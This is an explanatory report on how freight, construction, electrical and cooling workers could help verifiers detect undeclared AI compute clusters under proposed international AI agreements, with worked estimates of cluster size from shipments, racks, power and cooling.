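# What chip shippers, builders and utility workers could reveal about hidden AI clusters

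## Who outside the laboratory handles an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of computer chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one task, usually training or running a large AI model. The chips are accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI computation. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. AI laboratories use clusters but seldom build them alone. Freight companies deliver the hardware, builders construct the building that houses it, utilities and electricians supply the power, and cooling contractors handle the removal of heat.

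Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI models. A member state could secretly break such an agreement by running a hidden cluster, which is a group of connected accelerators that the state was required to declare but did not. The people who shipped, wired or cooled that cluster might know something that the state wants to conceal. No such agreement is in force, so the evidence on what these workers could reveal is indirect. It comes from engineering calculations, openly built data centers, chip smuggling, illegal cryptocurrency mines and secret weapons sites.

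### The parts of a cluster and its life

A common server design contains eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors and memory. Technicians stack the servers in racks, steel frames about as tall as a wardrobe, and run copper or fibre-optic cable from them to network switches. Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, switchgear (heavy circuit breakers and their controls) distributes the power, and batteries and generators provide backup. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which fans, chillers or liquid-filled pipes must carry out of the building.

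The usual unit for the size of an AI cluster is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. An H100 draws 700 watts. A data center with 5,000 of them needs about 6 megawatts (MW), as much as some 5,500 American homes, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

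Building an AI cluster starts with buying the hardware. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo build them into servers, and distributors resell them. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government programme will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Logistics workers then handle the shipment, including customs brokers, warehouse staff, drivers, and the freight forwarders who book and document transport for other firms.

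Work at the site normally starts long before the chips arrive, because leaving chips idle is expensive. Construction workers clear ground and pour foundations, or refit an existing building. A state hiding a cluster might prefer to refit. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data center, since smelters already have the heavy power lines that a big cluster needs.

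Electrical and utility workers handle interconnection, meaning the studies, lines, transformers and switchgear that join a large customer to the grid. The utility's engineers work out whether the existing lines can carry the new load, and then line crews and electricians build what is missing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists one evasion in which a state avoids the utility by putting the cluster inside a power plant. The plant's own staff then become possible witnesses instead. Cooling contractors, often called HVAC (heating, ventilation and air conditioning) contractors, fit the chillers, ducts and pumps. Some of the newest accelerators need liquid cooling, with pipes running right up to the racks, while some H100s are air-cooled.

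Installers bolt the servers into place, cable them and switch them on. Some work for the server maker, others for a contractor or the company that operates the building. The cluster then goes through commissioning, a round of tests before regular use. Electricians and cooling engineers commonly test the building first with dummy loads, which draw power and give off heat as servers would. The installers then test the servers by running real computation on them.

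A cluster needs repairs for as long as it runs, because some of its accelerators will always be failing. Under the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. A hidden cluster would therefore need a stock of spares, its own repair shop, or dealings with the black market, whose repair trade Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to watch. Logistics workers return whenever a part enters or leaves the site, and electricians and cooling technicians return whenever something needs maintenance, but the workers who built the hall may never come back.

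### Size limits in a draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the draft by Scher and colleagues, which is unusually specific about what a state would have to declare. It limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

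Nobody can enforce a limit on operations without knowing where the machines are, so the draft also limits hardware. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Chips count as one set if they share a location, if the links between their servers have a combined capacity of more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private owners have less computing power than the limit, while any frontier laboratory has far more.

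The number 16 follows from a division. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they reach 10^22 in roughly 630,000 seconds, or one week, and 10^24 only after two years. Larger clusters get there much sooner, as the calculations of Scher and colleagues show:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have it registered |
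|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume that every chip runs at its rated speed throughout. At half that speed, the times double, which makes little difference for the upper rows. The last column is also more explicit than the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to declare everything above the limit.

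Scher and colleagues argue that declarations alone are not enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back, and inspectors cannot check the use of chips they cannot find. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China already. That range is wide, but even the low end is enough for a serious violation.

Those chips would not have to sit together, either. Scher and Thiergart describe a state dividing a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. If this added 30% to the cost, a state set on cheating could pay it. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also assumes that training across scattered sites will lose little efficiency, but presents this as deliberately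 pessimistic. Better algorithms also reduce the size of cluster worth finding. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before.

The draft agreement's limit is so low that a state could break it without hiring a builder or telling a utility. Twenty-four H100s draw about 17 kilowatts, and many commercial buildings could take that load without a new power line or a new wall. All four trades are fully involved only in clusters of perhaps a thousand chips or more, which are also the ones that could reach the prohibited 10^24 in days.

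### Outside workers in the verification literature

The main papers on verifying AI agreements say very little about these workers. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods of detection and place whistleblowers among those that a state can use without the suspect's consent. In one sentence, they say that whistleblowers might be "employees, contractors, or local residents aware of suspicious activities". "Contractors" covers most builders, electricians and installers, but Wasil and colleagues do not say what a contractor would have noticed. They discuss incentives such as payments, anonymous channels and legal support, and warn that a determined state might block its workers from reaching a verifier at all.

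Scher and Thiergart cover the subject even more briefly. Their table of mechanisms has a one-sentence entry on human intelligence, meaning information obtained from people, which lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews but doesn't mention any trade. They rate its feasibility as high and the time to set it up as under a year, but they have low confidence in most such ratings and assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They also say whistleblowers could expose a secret data center that other methods would miss. The particular people they discuss keeping track of are the hundreds to thousands of experts in frontier AI, chip design and chip fabrication, a group that does not include electricians.

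The fullest list comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The item that sounds most relevant, "Information from data center suppliers", is only two sentences long and concerns suppliers' public statements and private documents, not what their staff might testify. An appendix on whistleblower programmes has more. There the authors set out who would have information about undeclared computing on a large scale, and besides researchers and officials they name:

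- construction and operations staff, including maintenance and security
- the staff of companies that supply chips, energy and other equipment
- the people who design and set up the cluster
- administrators in finance, procurement and law.

The list omits freight handlers, unless they count as supplier staff. It includes everyone else involved, from foundation work to repair, but again gives no indication of how much each would know.

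Baker and colleagues also give the best argument for paying attention to these workers. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer human researchers may be able to give a secret project away, but people will still have to build and maintain the data center. The published contributor lists for three well-known AI models range from 287 names for GPT-4 to 1,254 for Gemini, and Baker and colleagues note that such lists probably leave out construction, maintenance and supplier staff. Hiding a cluster can also create witnesses, since a state that put one under water to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work. However, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

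Scher and colleagues come closest to naming trades. In a four-sentence passage on human intelligence and interviews, they mention AI researchers, data center operators, HVAC technicians and hardware vendors, whose accounts could reveal undeclared facilities or discrepancies in what a state has reported. They add interviews with construction and maintenance personnel in one sentence on the search for clusters above 1,000 H100e.

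The same paper rates each method by cluster size. For a government searching its own territory, it rates interviews and human intelligence very useful down to 100 H100e, and whistleblower programmes only somewhat useful. For foreign verifiers, it rates whistleblower programmes very useful at every size from 16 to 100,000 H100e, and interviews only somewhat useful. The reversal makes sense, since a government can question its own residents at will, while a foreign inspector mostly has to wait for someone to come forward. The uniform rating for whistleblowers across sizes is harder to accept, because a cluster of 100,000 chips needs many workers from every trade, while one of 16 may need only two technicians.

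These passages are all expert judgement, and none rests on a trial with real drivers or electricians. The papers are also not independent, so their agreement that people could help should count as roughly one opinion. Aaron Scher is an author of two of them, Peter Barnett wrote with both Wasil and Scher, and Scher and Thiergart cite the report by Baker and colleagues, then unpublished, as the earlier work behind their entry on human intelligence.

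### What a witness may know, and what makes it testimony

A worker may know up to four things about a hidden cluster: that it exists, where it is, how large it is, and what it is for. Workers often know some of these without the others. A customs broker may learn that several thousand accelerators have entered the country, and so that a cluster probably exists, without learning where they went. A line worker knows the site's exact location and perhaps its load in megawatts, but may believe that the customer smelts aluminium. An installer sees the accelerators but, if the job covers a single room, doesn't see how many other rooms there are.

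Purpose is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The same racks can be used to train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that even power measurements could reliably distinguish the two if the operator wanted to deceive. Under a rule like the one in the MIRI draft, a witness would not need to know the purpose, because an undeclared set of chips above 16 H100e is a violation whatever it computes. The witness would only need to know that the building holds accelerators and that the state has not declared it. But most workers could not tell whether a site is on a confidential register. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately see some of their employer's declarations and compare them with what they have seen at work. The proposal is meant for the staff of known companies, and a subcontractor's pipefitter would be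 harder to include.

Knowledge also has to reach someone who can act on it. The chance of useful testimony is the chance that a worker sees something relevant, times the chance that they understand it if they see it, times the chance that they report it if they understand it. A state that wants silence can therefore target whichever of these is easiest to reduce. Compartmentation, the division of work so that each person learns only what their own task needs, reduces what people see. A cover story, a false but plausible account of what the site is for, makes it harder for workers to understand what they see. Threats, vetting and loyalty make them less likely to report it.

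## What each trade could calculate about size and location

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e makes a good worked example. The leading AI data centers were about that size in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It would be under 1% of the world's stock, which had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Yet in under three hours it could reach the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI draft prohibits. How much of it a driver or an electrician would notice depends heavily on which chips it contains.

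### The same computing power in three generations of hardware

The simplest version uses 100,000 actual H100s in 12,500 servers of eight. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lists a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for the company's own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, so the servers together need up to 127.5 MW. Switches and storage outside the servers also need power, and Epoch AI has allowed for them in two ways. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the H100's own 700 watts by 1.82 to cover everything else, which gives 127 MW. Its *Methodology* adds 14% to the power of the servers, which gives 145 MW. A reasonable round figure for IT power, meaning the servers and network equipment but not the cooling, is 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per H100.

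Newer chips do more work each, so comparing them takes a conversion, which Epoch AI bases on speed with 8-bit numbers:

H100e per accelerator = 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The formula divides by the H100's speed. Manufacturers often quote speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros, so anyone using the formula has to halve those figures first.

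The current GB300 NVL72 system holds 72 of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators in one rack. Lenovo, which sells a version of it, lists each accelerator at 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The rate without sparsity is half that, or 2.5 H100e, so a rack provides about 182 H100e and the whole cluster fits in 550 racks. NVIDIA says the GB300's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is "now in full production". It also holds 72 accelerators, but each provides 8.8 H100e.

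| | DGX H100 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per accelerator | 1 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Accelerators needed | 100,000 | 39,600 | 11,400 |
| Racks | 3,125 | 550 | 158 |
| Weight without packaging (tonnes) | 1,630 | 820 | no figure |
| Power of the servers (MW) | 128 | 74 | about 31 |
| Same, plus 14% for the network (MW) | 145 | 85 | about 36 |

The H100 column assumes four servers to a rack, the usual number in NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*, and its weight figure excludes the racks. For the GB300, the server maker HPE gives 3,300 pounds (1,497 kg) for a loaded rack, and Lenovo gives 135 kW. The power figures for Vera Rubin are much rougher. NVIDIA's datasheet gives no rack power, but a footnote on a smaller system assumes 1,800 watts per accelerator. The 31 MW figure uses that wattage multiplied by 1.53, the ratio of server power to chip power that Epoch AI calculated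 for an earlier rack.

The Rubin column also depends on how a treaty defines the H100e. Scher and colleagues define it by speed with 16-bit numbers. This makes no difference for the B300, but a Rubin accelerator is only four times as fast as an H100 by that measure. At that speed, 100,000 H100e would take 344 racks and about 68 MW of server power, more than double the figures in the table.

By either definition, the footprint of a cluster with a given amount of computing power is shrinking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. If that continues, the number of chips needed will halve about every 18 months.

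### Pallets, weights and declared values

If the boxes have honest labels, a shipper hardly needs to calculate, because the model name fixes the number of chips inside. "DGX H100" means eight and "GB300 NVL72" means 72. Smugglers mislabel shipments, though, and a handler would then have to work from weight:

accelerators = (total weight ÷ weight of one boxed server) × accelerators per server

A boxed DGX H100 weighs 170.45 kg (NVIDIA, 2023), so 12,500 of them weigh 2,131 tonnes, or 107 lorry loads at 20 tonnes each. The lorries might run out of floor space before they reach that weight. If the boxes are as large as those of the later DGX B300, which NVIDIA lists at roughly 0.7 by 1.2 metres, a standard European trailer holds 38 in a single layer, and the shipment needs about 330 loads.

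The newer DGX B300 is heavier, at 207.6 kg per box, but about 5,000 boxes would be enough if its accelerators match the speed that Lenovo gives. Together they would weigh just over 1,000 tonnes, half as much as the H100 servers.

Guessing wrongly how the chips travel causes a worse error. An importer could buy only the baseboards, each a circuit board with eight H100s on it, and fit them into locally made servers. A baseboard weighs 24 kg before packaging, according to NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, so 100,000 H100s could arrive as 300 tonnes of boards. A handler who mistook those boards for complete servers would count about 14,000 chips, one seventh of the true number. Whole racks are also hard to judge by weight. HPE's NVL4 system uses the same type of rack as the NVL72 but weighs 4,161 pounds, about a quarter more.

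Customs brokers and insurers see the value of a shipment, which leads to a power figure:

IT power in watts = declared value in dollars ÷ 26

A broker can estimate power by dividing a shipment's declared value by $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Epoch AI's figure for servers and network equipment. Epoch AI uses that rate for every chip generation because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. The H100 cluster would be worth about $3.4 billion, and a broker who cleared $340 million of it could infer 13 MW, or 10,000 H100s. At around $250,000 a server, the shipment would also be worth nearly $1,500 per kilogram, probably several times as much as ordinary servers, so a broker might notice it even if it was described as "computer parts". If the importer declares half the true value, the broker's estimate will be half as large.

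Each of these calculations covers only what one firm has carried. If ten forwarders split the H100 servers evenly, each can account for 10,000 chips and has no way of knowing about the other 90,000. A forwarder's count is therefore a lower limit. Adding several forwarders' counts together can make the total too high, because one box may pass through three firms, and a verifier without serial numbers would count it three times.

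A parts dealer could estimate the size of a whole cluster from its order of spare compute trays, the flat metal units that hold four accelerators each. Lenovo recommends keeping at least 2% extra. The GB300 cluster has 9,900 trays, so it would need about 200 spares, which weigh less than six tonnes and fit in one lorry. A dealer who knew the 2% rule could divide the number of spares by 0.02 to get about 9,900 trays, or 39,600 accelerators. A state hiding a cluster would probably keep a larger stock because it could not count on resupply, and the estimate would then be too high.

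The lorry driver who makes the final delivery knows the most about location. A broker or an airport handler knows only the address on the documents, which may belong to a distributor, a server assembler or a warehouse where a different haulier collects the goods.

### Racks and network cables

Installers can count accelerators directly:

accelerators = racks × servers per rack × accelerators per server

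The H100 cluster has 3,125 racks, each with four servers of eight GPUs, for a total of 100,000 GPUs. An installer who has lost track of the server models can use power as a check. A rack with four DGX H100s draws up to 40.8 kW and a GB300 rack draws about 135 kW, while a rack of ordinary servers commonly draws 10 kW or less. The check only works with the power the racks actually draw. HPE advises customers to provide 192 kW for each GB300 rack, although its nominal draw is 132 kW, so dividing the supply capacity by the nominal draw would overcount the racks by 45%.

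A cabling contractor could also count accelerators by counting network ports. NVIDIA lists 72 ports of 800 gigabits per second on a GB300 rack, one for each accelerator. A contractor who fitted 39,600 of these ports has therefore counted the cluster's accelerators, even without knowing the chip's name. The count has to exclude cables between switches, because large networks have several layers of switches and each further layer can add about as many cables again. Someone who counted every fibre in the building could overestimate the number of accelerators by a factor of two or three.

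A single 800-gigabit link is also 32 times the limit above which the MIRI draft counts linked servers as one set of chips.

An installer's count can be exact and still cover very little of the cluster. NVIDIA's standard H100 installation contains between 31 and 127 servers, so the largest version has 1,016 accelerators. A crew that built only one of these would have seen 1% of the example cluster. Labels might help the crew estimate the rest, because NVIDIA advises electricians to mark every power connection with the number of its distribution unit and circuit breaker. A crew that found units 61 to 72 in its own room could reasonably suspect that another 60 existed, unless the operator had chosen the numbers to mislead.

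Several physical features separate AI hardware from ordinary servers:

- Every accelerator in a GB300 rack connects to nine switch trays in the same rack through a block of copper cables at the back. Ordinary servers have nothing like it.
- The design that NVIDIA publishes for B300 servers has separate networks for traffic between accelerators and for storage. The first commonly uses InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers.
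- Coolant hoses run into each rack, though not in H100 halls that use air.
- Each H100 rack needs at least three power feeds. The server shuts down if fewer than four of its six power supplies have electricity, and the two feeds that suit ordinary equipment would leave only three working after a failure.

An installer who has seen these features can be almost certain that the building is for AI. It is harder to tell whether the operator means to train models or run finished ones, and the best physical clue is the cabling between racks. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit under which groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. Running a text model would still be practical, but the groups could not efficiently share one training run. If that is right, a site meant only for running models could operate without most of the expensive cabling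 between racks. A hall where every accelerator has a fast link to every other is equipped for training, but an operator might install the same network just to keep the option of training later, or because NVIDIA's standard design includes it.

### Transformers and electrical load

Utility workers start from the power of the whole site, which includes cooling, lighting and losses:

accelerators = (site power ÷ PUE) ÷ power per accelerator

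Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by its IT power. With a PUE of 1.3, the H100 cluster needs 169 MW. Dividing 169 MW by the PUE gives 130 MW of IT power, and dividing that by 1.3 kW per accelerator gives 100,000 chips. The power per accelerator has to include the chip's share of the server and network. Someone who used only the H100's own 700 watts would count 186,000 chips.

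The utility's engineers may know the site power from the customer's application. A line worker is more likely to see a transformer's rating plate, which gives its capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA). Multiplying MVA by the power factor, the share of the current that does useful work, gives megawatts. NVIDIA assumes a power factor of 0.95, so the site needs 178 MVA. If the substation has four 60 MVA transformers, so that three can carry the load when one fails, the worker sees 240 MVA on the plates and must guess how much of that capacity the site uses.

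| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in normal use | 180 MVA (one spare) | 240 MVA (no spare) |
| At a power factor of 0.95 | 171 MW | 228 MW |
| Share that the site needs at its peak | 80%, or 137 MW | 100%, or 228 MW |
| IT power | 98 MW (PUE of 1.4) | 190 MW (PUE of 1.2) |
| Number of H100s | 67,000 (1.45 kW each) | 150,000 (1.27 kW each) |

The PUE values are those Epoch AI assumes for a site's peak, 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The true figure of 100,000 lies inside the range, whose top is a little over twice its bottom. But the worker has also assumed that the chips are H100s. With GB300 racks, the same substation could supply between 115,000 and 256,000 H100e, and with Vera Rubin perhaps 610,000. A worker who knows nothing about the chips would therefore have a range of 67,000 to 610,000, a factor of nine. Learning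 the chips' model number from a driver would narrow that range more than any improvement in the electrical measurements.

Power per H100e varies similarly among openly operated sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. These estimates imply 1.27 kW per H100e at New Carlisle and 0.85 kW at Colossus 2.

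Redundant circuits could also lead electricians inside the building to overestimate its load. In NVIDIA's standard arrangement, each H100 rack has three circuits, and any two can carry the whole load. A rack that draws 40.8 kW therefore has three circuits of between 21 and 33 kW each, depending on the voltage and breaker size. An electrician who added up the circuits would get between 63 and 98 kW, which is 50 to 140% too high. Backup generators are a better guide at some sites because operators often match them to peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have far less backup than that.

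Phased building adds to the error because a utility may build a substation for the load that the customer expects in several years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of IT power at that site today and 395 MW in late 2028, so an estimate of today's power based on equipment sized for 2028 would be two thirds too high. Computing power would grow even faster, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e, because Google would be adding newer chips.

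Utility staff who read meters avoid the problem of spare transformers but may underestimate a cluster's size. Epoch AI puts the average draw of large AI data centers at 60 to 80% of their capacity. At 70%, the example site averages 118 MW, and the formula gives only 70,000 H100s. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, reports that clusters shared by many clients often use only 30 to 40% of their computing capacity, and that their contracted grid capacity is often underused too. A state racing to finish one secret training run would probably keep its chips busier.

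How a site's power use changes over time can also suggest what it is doing. In large training runs, thousands of accelerators calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. NVIDIA also warns that the failure of one server stops the job on every server, which a grid operator might see as a sudden drop of many megawatts and a later recovery. When a site runs models for the public, its power use tends to follow users' daily habits.

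A capable operator can hide much of this by smoothing its power draw. NVIDIA fits the Vera Rubin rack with capacitors to cushion steep swings, and batteries or useless computation could fill longer gaps in demand. Any large customer has reason to smooth its load, because swings can damage equipment, so a flat load neither proves nor rules out an AI cluster.

Whatever their uncertainty about size, utility workers know the location exactly, unless the state keeps them away by generating power at the site.

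### Chillers, pumps and coolant

A cooling contractor can work backwards from cooling capacity to IT power:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units in use) ÷ cooling overhead

In Epoch AI's version of this formula, the cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. If the overhead is 1.1, the H100 cluster needs 143 MW of cooling. Contractors in many countries measure cooling in tons of refrigeration. One ton is 3.517 kW, so 143 MW is about 40,700 tons.

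Suppose a contractor installs 50 chillers of 1,000 tons each. Together they can remove 176 MW of heat, which suggests 160 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100s. If nine of the chillers are spares, the same calculation gives 101,000.

Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, are rated in a larger ton of 4.396 kW. The tower ton is larger because a tower also removes the heat produced by the chiller's compressor. Confusing the two tons causes an error of 25%. Epoch AI cites a permit for Google's Omaha site that lists a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At three gallons per minute per tower ton, that is 48,160 tons, or 212 MW of heat.

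Liquid cooling allows a better count because the equipment connects directly to the racks. The coolant passes through a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers. HPE's standard CDU can remove 1.3 MW of heat and serves at most eight GB300 racks, so the example needs 69 CDUs. A contractor who multiplies 69 CDUs by eight racks per CDU and 72 accelerators per rack gets 39,744 accelerators, within 1% of the true number.

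Estimating from rated cooling capacity is much less accurate. Eight GB300 racks put less than 1 MW of heat into the liquid, well below the 1.3 MW rating of HPE's unit. Supermicro's datasheet, *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), lists a 1.8 MW CDU for the same number of racks. Using the rated capacity would overestimate the cluster's size by about a third with HPE's unit and by 85% with Supermicro's.

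A pipefitter who knows how much liquid flows through a rack still needs its temperatures:

heat in kW = 4.2 × flow in litres per second × temperature rise in °C

A pipefitter who judged the load from the size of the pipes alone could be wrong by a factor of three, because the flow needed to remove the same heat depends on how warm the coolant is when it enters. Lenovo specifies 59 litres a minute for a GB300 rack if the coolant enters at 25°C and 177 litres a minute if it enters at 45°C. For a rack that puts about 120 kW into the liquid, the formula gives a temperature rise of 29°C in the first case and 10°C in the second, so the coolant leaves at about 55°C in both.

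Splitting the work among contractors creates larger errors. Lenovo's racks put about 90% of their heat into liquid and 10% into the room's air. HPE reports a similar split for the earlier GB200 rack, with 115 kW going into liquid and 17 kW into air. A firm that installed only the air conditioning for the GB300 cluster would be handling about 7 MW of heat. If it didn't know about the liquid system, it would mistake the hall for an ordinary data center a tenth of the true size.

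Newer hardware also makes chillers a weaker clue. The GB300 accepts coolant at up to 45°C, and NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin rack for the same temperature with no air cooling. Outdoor air can cool water to that temperature in most climates, so the operator can use dry coolers (large radiators with fans) and may not need chillers. The heat still has to leave the building, but a verifier who interviewed only chiller technicians might miss the site. Like electricians, cooling workers who visit the site know exactly where it is.

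### Smelters, cryptocurrency mines and cloud sites

A 169 MW load could plausibly belong to an aluminium smelter instead of an AI cluster, since a smelter also draws a large, steady current day and night. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter with this load would produce about 106,000 tonnes a year. Around 290 tonnes of metal would leave every day, and roughly twice that weight of alumina, the raw material, would arrive. The H100 cluster receives 2,131 tonnes of servers once and then very little. A lorry driver or a railway clerk could therefore tell that a site wasn't really a smelter, even if the utility had no reason to doubt that it was. An electrician inside would also know, because a smelter feeds enormous direct currents through heavy metal bars and has no server racks.

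The cluster would be much harder to detect if it took part of a real smelter's power supply. A plant with a 500 MW connection could shut down a third of its production and power the cluster without any new line. The utility would see the same total demand as before, and the plant would still ship metal.

Cryptocurrency mines resemble clusters more closely, with rows of machines running at full power and giving off heat. A typical mining machine draws about 3.5 kW, so 130 MW would run about 37,000 of them. Each machine works almost independently and needs only a slow internet connection, so a cabling contractor would find none of a cluster's 800-gigabit links. Miners also lose little if the power fails for an hour, and many do without backup generators. NVIDIA requires batteries and generators behind every feed to its H100 racks, an expense few miners would accept. Brokers could notice the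 difference in price, because mining machines cost perhaps a twentieth as much per watt as AI servers.

Ordinary cloud data centers, which store files and run websites, are the hardest to rule out from outside the hall. They use the same transformers, generators and chillers, and their operators want reliable power for the same reasons. A utility planner could not tell a 169 MW cloud site from the example by its equipment. Someone inside usually could, from the power per rack and the cabling. But many cloud companies also run lawful AI clusters, which differ from hidden ones only in that the state has declared the chips.

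### The calculations at 10 MW

A state could split its chips among smaller sites. A site with 10 MW of IT power could hold about 7,700 H100s in 240 racks, or 65 GB300 racks with 11,800 H100e. With Vera Rubin, it might hold 28,000 H100e in 44 racks, by the 8-bit definition. Thirteen of the H100 sites would match the computing power of the larger example, and one alone could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half.

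The roughly 960 H100 servers weigh 164 tonnes in their boxes and would need between nine and 26 lorries. Their declared value would be around $260 million. The site needs 13 MW from the grid, so one 15 MVA transformer would be enough, plus a spare. It also needs about 3,100 tons of refrigeration for cooling. A GB300 version would need nine of HPE's coolant distribution units.

A single forwarder, installation crew or electrical contractor could handle all of its trade's work at a site, so the errors from split work would mostly disappear and any one of them might know the site's size. The utility would have less reason to be curious, because large factories and ordinary data centers commonly use 13 MW. Epoch AI says its database may miss many sites below 100 MW. Witnesses from one site would know nothing about the other twelve.

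The table below assumes that workers see their normal share of the job and that nobody has lied to them about it.

| Group | Existence | Location | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics workers | Strong evidence from model names, weak from weight alone | Final driver knows it, while brokers may know only a warehouse | Lower limit, based on the share they carried | AI hardware if the labels are honest, but not its use |
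| Installers | Near certain | Exact | Exact for their own rooms, with hints of the rest from cables and labels | AI hardware, and whether the network would suit training |
| Electrical and utility workers | A large load from outside, AI racks from inside | Exact | Within a factor of about two if they know the chip, or nine if they do not | Weak clues from the shape of the load |
| Cooling workers | A large source of heat, or AI racks if they connect the coolant | Exact | Within 1% from CDUs at eight racks each, far less certain from rated capacity or one part of the system | Liquid cooling suggests AI, but not its use |

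## What openly built AI data centers give away

The companies that build large AI data centers today have no treaty to evade and announce most of their sites, though they keep some details from competitors and neighbours. Their projects therefore show how much outsiders can learn when owners make only a modest effort at secrecy, and how many people it takes to build a site.

### Measuring a site from outside

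Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs a public database of AI data centers. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. It has since grown to 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Epoch AI now estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to the largest, and started with the United States.

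The search for a site usually begins with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a *New York Times* report. Knowing only the county, the researchers looked through satellite images until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings they recognised from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, coming across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park. That suggests Epoch AI's database was still missing many large American data centers that nobody had tried to conceal.

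A warehouse can look much like a data center from above, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation. It estimates power by measuring the fans and cooling units and comparing them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Air-quality permits list the number and capacity of the generators, and the permit applications often include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI's use, Epoch AI had six sources on power, with figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

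The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but where Epoch AI has another figure to compare, the model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the errors at an unfamiliar site are probably larger. One early estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A pipefitter who worked there could have corrected the mistake.

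The method does not work at all for some sites. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI may also be missing sites below 100 MW, which together could have a significant amount of computing power. A hidden cluster with 130 MW of IT power would be just above that size if it were built at one site, but if it were divided into 10 MW sites, each would be far below it.

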